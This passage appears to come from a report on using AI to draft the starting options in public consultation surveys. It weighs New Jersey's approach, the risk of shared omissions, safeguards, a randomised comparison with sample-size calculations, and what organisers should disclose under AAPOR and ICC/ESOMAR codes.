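Citizens Foundation makes the fullest defence of New Jersey's method. In its account of the project, it writes that "Workers helped set the agenda" and that subject-matter experts reviewed the outputs at each stage. Elsewhere it writes that "AI accelerated the work; people decided". The foundation has an interest in its own tools, but as with the models, that is a reason to test its arguments rather than dismiss them.

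One argument for AI drafting is that somebody always has to choose the first options. This is true. In past surveys, researchers wrote the card of job values and officials wrote New York's starting options. An organiser who rejects AI drafts and uses a list written by three members of staff may end up with a narrower set of options. The argument fails only when the alternative is to ask the public first, because people outside the organisation then supply the content.

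Expert editing protects well against slanted wording, because an editor can see a loaded phrase. It protects less well against omissions, because the editor has to think of something that isn't on the page. Bhat and colleagues found that people who are shown suggestions spend their effort judging them instead of coming up with ideas. Their participants were writing short posts while suggested text appeared at the cursor, whereas a labour economist reviewing options in a spreadsheet has more knowledge and more time. But an economist given forty fluent drafts may well work in the same way, going down the list and deciding what to keep. Experts may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the research that a model draws on.

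The claim that people still decide because they do the ranking depends on whether they could add options. Voters in New York could, and eight of their ten highest-scoring options were submissions. In New Jersey, there is no record of any submission reaching the vote. Workers there ranked the 96 options, which matters when a government has to set priorities, but they did not decide what was on the list. Citizens Foundation's statement that workers helped to set the agenda is therefore true of the issues that went forward to Policy Synth, but not of the survey. The foundation also reports that Beth Simone Noveck praised Policy Synth's speed and scale but warned against substituting machines for human input. A closed list of AI-drafted options comes closer to doing that than a list that voters can add to.

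Critics of such lists are right that a ranking can't recover a missing option. Kalton and Schuman state the general objection that a closed question may offer answers that don't suit the people answering, and may influence what they choose. This holds for every closed list, however many people vote and however well the votes are counted. The objection is much weaker when participants can submit their own options, provided that the organiser admits them promptly and they get enough votes.

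The other criticism applies only to AI. Finke and Casper observe that people have varied and idiosyncratic biases, whereas a model's biases are copied across hundreds of millions of uses. Suppose ten towns each run a survey on buses, and each has a 30% chance of leaving out wheelchair access. If the towns draft their lists independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they all use one model and it gives every town the same list, the chance is 30%. On average, three towns in ten miss the issue either way, but with independent lists at least one town almost certainly asks about wheelchair access, and the others can learn from its results.

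Real surveys fall between these extremes. Terwiesch and colleagues found sameness in model-written lists, which supports the criticism, but changing the prompt reduced that sameness. Models from different companies don't all lean the same way, as the results for xAI and Google illustrate. Organisers who write their own lists may also copy from one another or from the same few reports. The risk of shared omissions is greatest when many organisers use the same platform and built-in prompt, and none of them compares the drafts with anything local people have said.

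## Designing a survey that limits and measures the influence of its starting options

An organiser can choose from six main safeguards. Five limit one or more of the four ways that starting options can influence a survey: missing issues, slanted wording, the extra votes that early options collect, and the effect of reading options on what people submit. The sixth lets people reject the question if it rules out their answer.

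| Safeguard | What it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone for an answer before showing any option | What people submit, missing issues | A minute or so per person, and many more answers to sort |
| Draw the starting options from those answers | Missing issues, slanted wording | A first round before voting opens |
| Mix options from residents, opposed groups and several models | Missing issues, slanted wording | Negotiation, and more editing |
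| Reserve votes for submissions | Early options' extra votes | Slightly less precise scores for starting options |
| Let an outside panel add options | Missing issues | Fees, and perhaps a week |
| Let people reject the question | Answers that the question rules out | A figure that the organiser may not want to publish |

### Asking for an answer before showing any option

If the council asks each resident for an idea before she sees any options, the options can't have shaped her answer. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used this order to write guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines and wars. Participants learned about the issue, answered open questions and then judged each other's answers. GPT-4 drafted policy clauses from the answers with the broadest support across demographic groups. The team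 ran the process three times. Each run took about two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. The organisers still had some influence over the answers because they chose the background material.

Without examples, however, people may not know what sort of answer to give. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a consultation in which about 1,000 people used a modified version of Polis to propose rules for a language model. In pilots without starting statements, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the survey's scope. For the main survey, the researchers made everyone vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it also meant people read up to 30 statements before writing their own.

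The council could instead show the form of an answer with an example from another subject: "If we were asking about libraries, you might write 'Open on Sundays'." Anyone who can't think of an idea should be able to skip to the voting.

*Collective Constitutional AI* suggests that its starting statements were unlikely to have made much difference, because the final pool had 275 statements and only the first few voters were more likely to see the starting ones. The paper did not test this, and the argument applies better to votes than to submissions. The first people to submit had read mostly starting statements, and later participants read what those people wrote. The starting statements could therefore have kept some influence after they had become a small part of the pool.

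The council could draw its starting options from residents' answers by collecting 100 to 200 of them, merging the duplicates and opening the voting with about 30. It needs to choose these first residents carefully, because if they all come from its mailing list, the people it already hears from will shape the survey instead of the model. Konya and colleagues recruited 200 to 300 people matched to the US census for their first round. The council could get a reasonable mix more cheaply by asking people at bus stops across the district, as well as some who have stopped using the bus.

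### Opposed groups and an outside panel

A list written entirely by residents may lack the unpopular choices that a council has to consider. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis consultations, in which organisers had written a median of 23 starting statements. Disagreements made up 29.4% of votes on those statements but only 17.0% of votes on participants' statements. Organisers may have been more willing to raise contentious points, or participants may have written what they expected others to like. Polis also tends to show people statements that others have agreed with, which could explain some of the gap. Whatever the cause, a council that wants difficult choices in the pool should probably write a few itself.

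Opposed groups can supply other starting options. A passengers' group and a motorists' group could each write five, then check the other group's options for misleading wording. The motorists would notice that "Give buses a clear run" doesn't mention the lane that cars would lose. For a survey about AI, the organiser could invite an AI company and a group that wants to stop AI development. A small group would get as many options as a large one, but voters could still give its options low scores.

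An outside panel is most useful for finding issues that everyone else has missed. Its members should write their own lists before they see the council's draft, so that they do more than judge what is already there. Konya and colleagues found their experts through personal contacts, which is quick but may bring in people who share the organisers' gaps in knowledge. The council could instead ask a disability group, a school and a night-shift employer to nominate one person each.

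A model can also look for gaps after people have answered. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which groups of four or five people discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes. At set intervals, a bot introduced arguments that the group had not raised. This broadened the range of arguments even when participants knew the bot was an AI. Adding arguments to a conversation differs from adding options to a survey, but the council could similarly let the model add a few options after residents have answered. It should record which options the model added. Labelling them on the voting screen might change how people vote, so the labels could appear in the published results instead.

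### Reserving votes and letting people reject the question

Ovadya's principle of "fair hearing" for collective response systems is that every response should have a chance to be heard and to end up as the best. Polis tries to achieve this by giving new statements extra exposure. A statement with no votes is roughly ten times as likely to come up next as one with twenty evenly divided votes. But if the first few people who see a new statement click "pass", its priority can fall so low that hardly anyone else sees it. Gelauff also found that a software bug had given all statements equal priority from March 2025 to July 2026, so new statements got no boost.

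Guaranteeing each submission a minimum number of appearances is safer than using a formula that reacts to the first few votes. Suppose the bus survey has 30 starting options, 25 submissions and 20,000 votes, which produce 40,000 appearances. Guaranteeing each submission 200 appearances uses 5,000 of them. This widens the margin of error on the starting options to ±2.9 points, only slightly more than the ±2.7 they would have if submissions received no votes. A survey with 2,200 votes has just 4,400 appearances, so it would need a lower minimum or fewer submissions. Whatever the survey's size, the council should check the actual appearance counts while voting is still open.

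None of these measures helps someone who thinks the council is asking the wrong question. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) classifies public processes by how much power an authority hands over. When a process only informs the authority's decision, the authority also chooses the question that participants have to answer. Both consultations about AI were of this kind, and in the 2023 survey the organiser removed a submission that rejected AI altogether.

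The council could add a button labelled "This is the wrong question", with a box for comments, and report how many people used it. In a survey on making AI safe, the button would be for people who object to being asked to rank safety measures at all. The option pool should still include answers that reject the usual solutions, such as "Do not build more powerful AI".

### A randomised comparison of starting options

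Safeguards reduce the influence of the starting options but don't measure it. To measure it, the organiser can randomly assign people to one of three parallel surveys. One starts with options drafted by AI, another with options drafted by people, and the third with none. The question, introduction and recruitment method are the same in all three.

1. People in the two arms with starting options vote on ten pairs. People in the third arm skip this step.
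2. Everyone writes one answer to the survey's question.
3. People in the two voting arms vote on two more pairs, drawn from five options that both lists contain. These five don't appear in the first ten pairs.
4. Staff who don't know which arm an answer came from sort all the answers into one set of themes.

Participants in the test have to see the options before they answer, because otherwise the options can't affect their answers. The council can still ask everyone outside the test for their answers before showing them the options. It should also keep new submissions out of the voting until the test is over. Otherwise, one early idea about fares could prompt several more, and the arms would differ for reasons other than their starting lists.

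The answers in the third arm show what people raise without prompting. If many people there mention wheelchair access and the AI-drafted list doesn't, the list has missed an issue. If people who read the AI-drafted list propose more apps than people in the third arm, reading it has probably affected what they submit. If the human-drafted list shifts people's answers by the same amount, the effect comes from seeing a list, whoever wrote it.

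Comparing the highest-ranked themes in the two voting arms shows how much the choice of list changes the result, including the effects of any issues it omits and any slant in its wording. The five shared options test more narrowly whether the other options on a list change how people judge the same proposal. These five should be paired only with each other, so that each is compared with the same alternatives in both arms.

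Comparing one AI-drafted list with one human-drafted list is not enough to draw conclusions about AI drafting in general, because the whole difference could come from one unusually good or bad list. A stronger test would use several AI-drafted lists from different prompts and models, and several lists from different teams of people, with each participant seeing one list at random. The analysis would have to account for differences between lists as well as between participants.

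### How many people the comparison needs

Suppose a theme appears in 20% of answers in one arm and 30% in another. The number of answers needed in each arm is approximately:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the theme's shares in the two arms. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the test's power) at 80%. The result is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 answers per arm.

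If people submit ideas only when they feel like it, the number of participants depends on how often they do:

| Change in a theme's share | Answers needed per arm | People per arm at the 2023 OpenAI survey's rate | People per arm at the OECD survey's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 78 | 1,800 | 240 |
| 20% to 30% | 290 | 6,600 | 910 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 9,800 | 1,350 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 | 24,800 | 3,400 |

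A test that relies on volunteers would need almost 20,000 people across its three arms to detect a rise from 20% to 30% at the OpenAI survey's rate of 44 retained submissions per 1,000 people. That rate excludes an unknown number of rejected submissions, but even at the OECD's rate of about one submission for every three sessions, the test would need about 2,700 people.

Relying on volunteers would also weaken the comparison, because people who submit an idea after reading a list may differ from those who submit one without a list. Asking everyone for an answer avoids most of this problem and reduces the required sample to about 290 people per arm, plus extra to allow for those who skip the question.

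In practice the test needs more people than that. If the council checks ten themes, it should apply a stricter threshold to each to avoid false alarms. Dividing the 5% level by ten raises the requirement to about 490 answers per arm. Sorting errors also raise it. Suppose the sorters find 80% of the answers that belong to a theme and wrongly add 5% of the others. A real rise from 20% to 30% then appears as a rise from 20% to 27.5%, and detecting it takes about 500 answers per arm, or 850 if the council also checks ten themes.

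The shared options need a separate calculation. Two votes per person produce four appearances, an average of 0.8 for each of the five options. Detecting a ten-point difference in an option's score takes about 390 appearances per arm, which requires about 490 people per arm. Detecting a five-point difference would require nearly 2,000. These figures are slightly too low because they treat all votes as independent.

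With 500 people per arm, the test would need about as many participants as one of Konya and colleagues' $10,000 runs. That is a lot of people for a town of 40,000. A platform that hosts many surveys could run the test more easily and share the results, though findings from a survey about buses might not apply to one about AI.

### What to publish

Someone outside the council can judge its starting list only from a record of how the list came about. The council should publish:

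- the name and version of each model, the dates of use and every prompt
- the raw drafts, including those that staff cut, beside the edited versions
- every rejected or merged submission, with the reason and any abusive text removed
- the origin of each option, the date it joined the pool, its number of appearances and its number of wins
- the results of the merge audit and the number of people who rejected the question

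Showing the raw drafts beside the edited versions would let readers see how much the experts changed, which they can't tell from a statement that experts edited the list. In the main study in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 British adults gave a model their views on political proposals, then edited the paragraphs it wrote until these reflected their opinions. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most changes were minor. Labour economists reviewing a public survey may edit more thoroughly, and the study's drafts may have needed fewer changes because the model worked from the participants' own views.

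Existing disclosure rules cover only part of this record. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) added rules on AI to its code in June 2026. The comparison below covers AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) and the ICC/ESOMAR *International Code on Market, Opinion and Social Research and Data Analytics* (2025), published jointly by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and the research association ESOMAR.

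| What to publish | AAPOR, 2026 | ICC/ESOMAR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of the question and options | Required | Enough about the method to judge the conclusions |
| Models and prompts used for drafting | Not listed | Not listed |
| Raw drafts and edits | Not listed | Not listed |
| How AI screened and merged submissions | The task, the platform, its decision rules and any human checks | Whether AI played a significant role, and the extent of human oversight |
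| Rejected submissions, with reasons | A discussion of any data left out | Not listed |
| Origin and vote count of each option | Not listed | Not listed |
| Use of AI to interpret the results | Not listed | Whether AI played a significant role, and the extent of human oversight |

Some general rules could cover part of what the table marks as not listed. AAPOR expects researchers to share anonymised data on request, which might include the votes on each option. It also requires them to disclose instructions given to chatbots, but in the context of interviews and other ways of collecting answers. ICC/ESOMAR requires researchers to be open about known or suspected biases, so an organiser who suspected that a model had skewed the list should say so. Neither code is law, and a town council is unlikely to belong to either organisation, but it can follow both codes voluntarily.

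AAPOR's omission of drafting appears deliberate. The task force that proposed its AI rules argues in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) that help with writing questions doesn't generally need disclosure, because readers can inspect the finished questions. This is a good argument about wording but a much weaker one about missing issues, since a finished list doesn't show what the model never suggested or what an editor cut.

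The task force also has a longer, optional list for studies that others may want to reproduce, which covers the model's version, dates of use, prompts, settings and code. Rothschild and colleagues intend it mainly for AI that interviews people or processes their answers, but an organiser could also use it for drafting with little extra work. Guidance on public participation is less specific. Ovadya and colleagues want the record of a process to be transparent and understandable to people who did not take part, and propose a "Democratic System Card" for evaluating the process.

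Several organisers have published parts of the record, but none appears to have published all of it. New Jersey disclosed that AI drafted its options and experts edited them. *Collective Constitutional AI* lists its starting statements in an appendix, and Konya and colleagues put their code and data online. Polis comes closest to a full record of votes and origins, because an organiser can let anyone download each statement's author, its votes and whether a moderator accepted it. The download includes votes on statements that moderators later removed, so readers can test whether the removals changed the result. But Polis doesn't log moderators' decisions as they make them or tell participants whether their statements were accepted.
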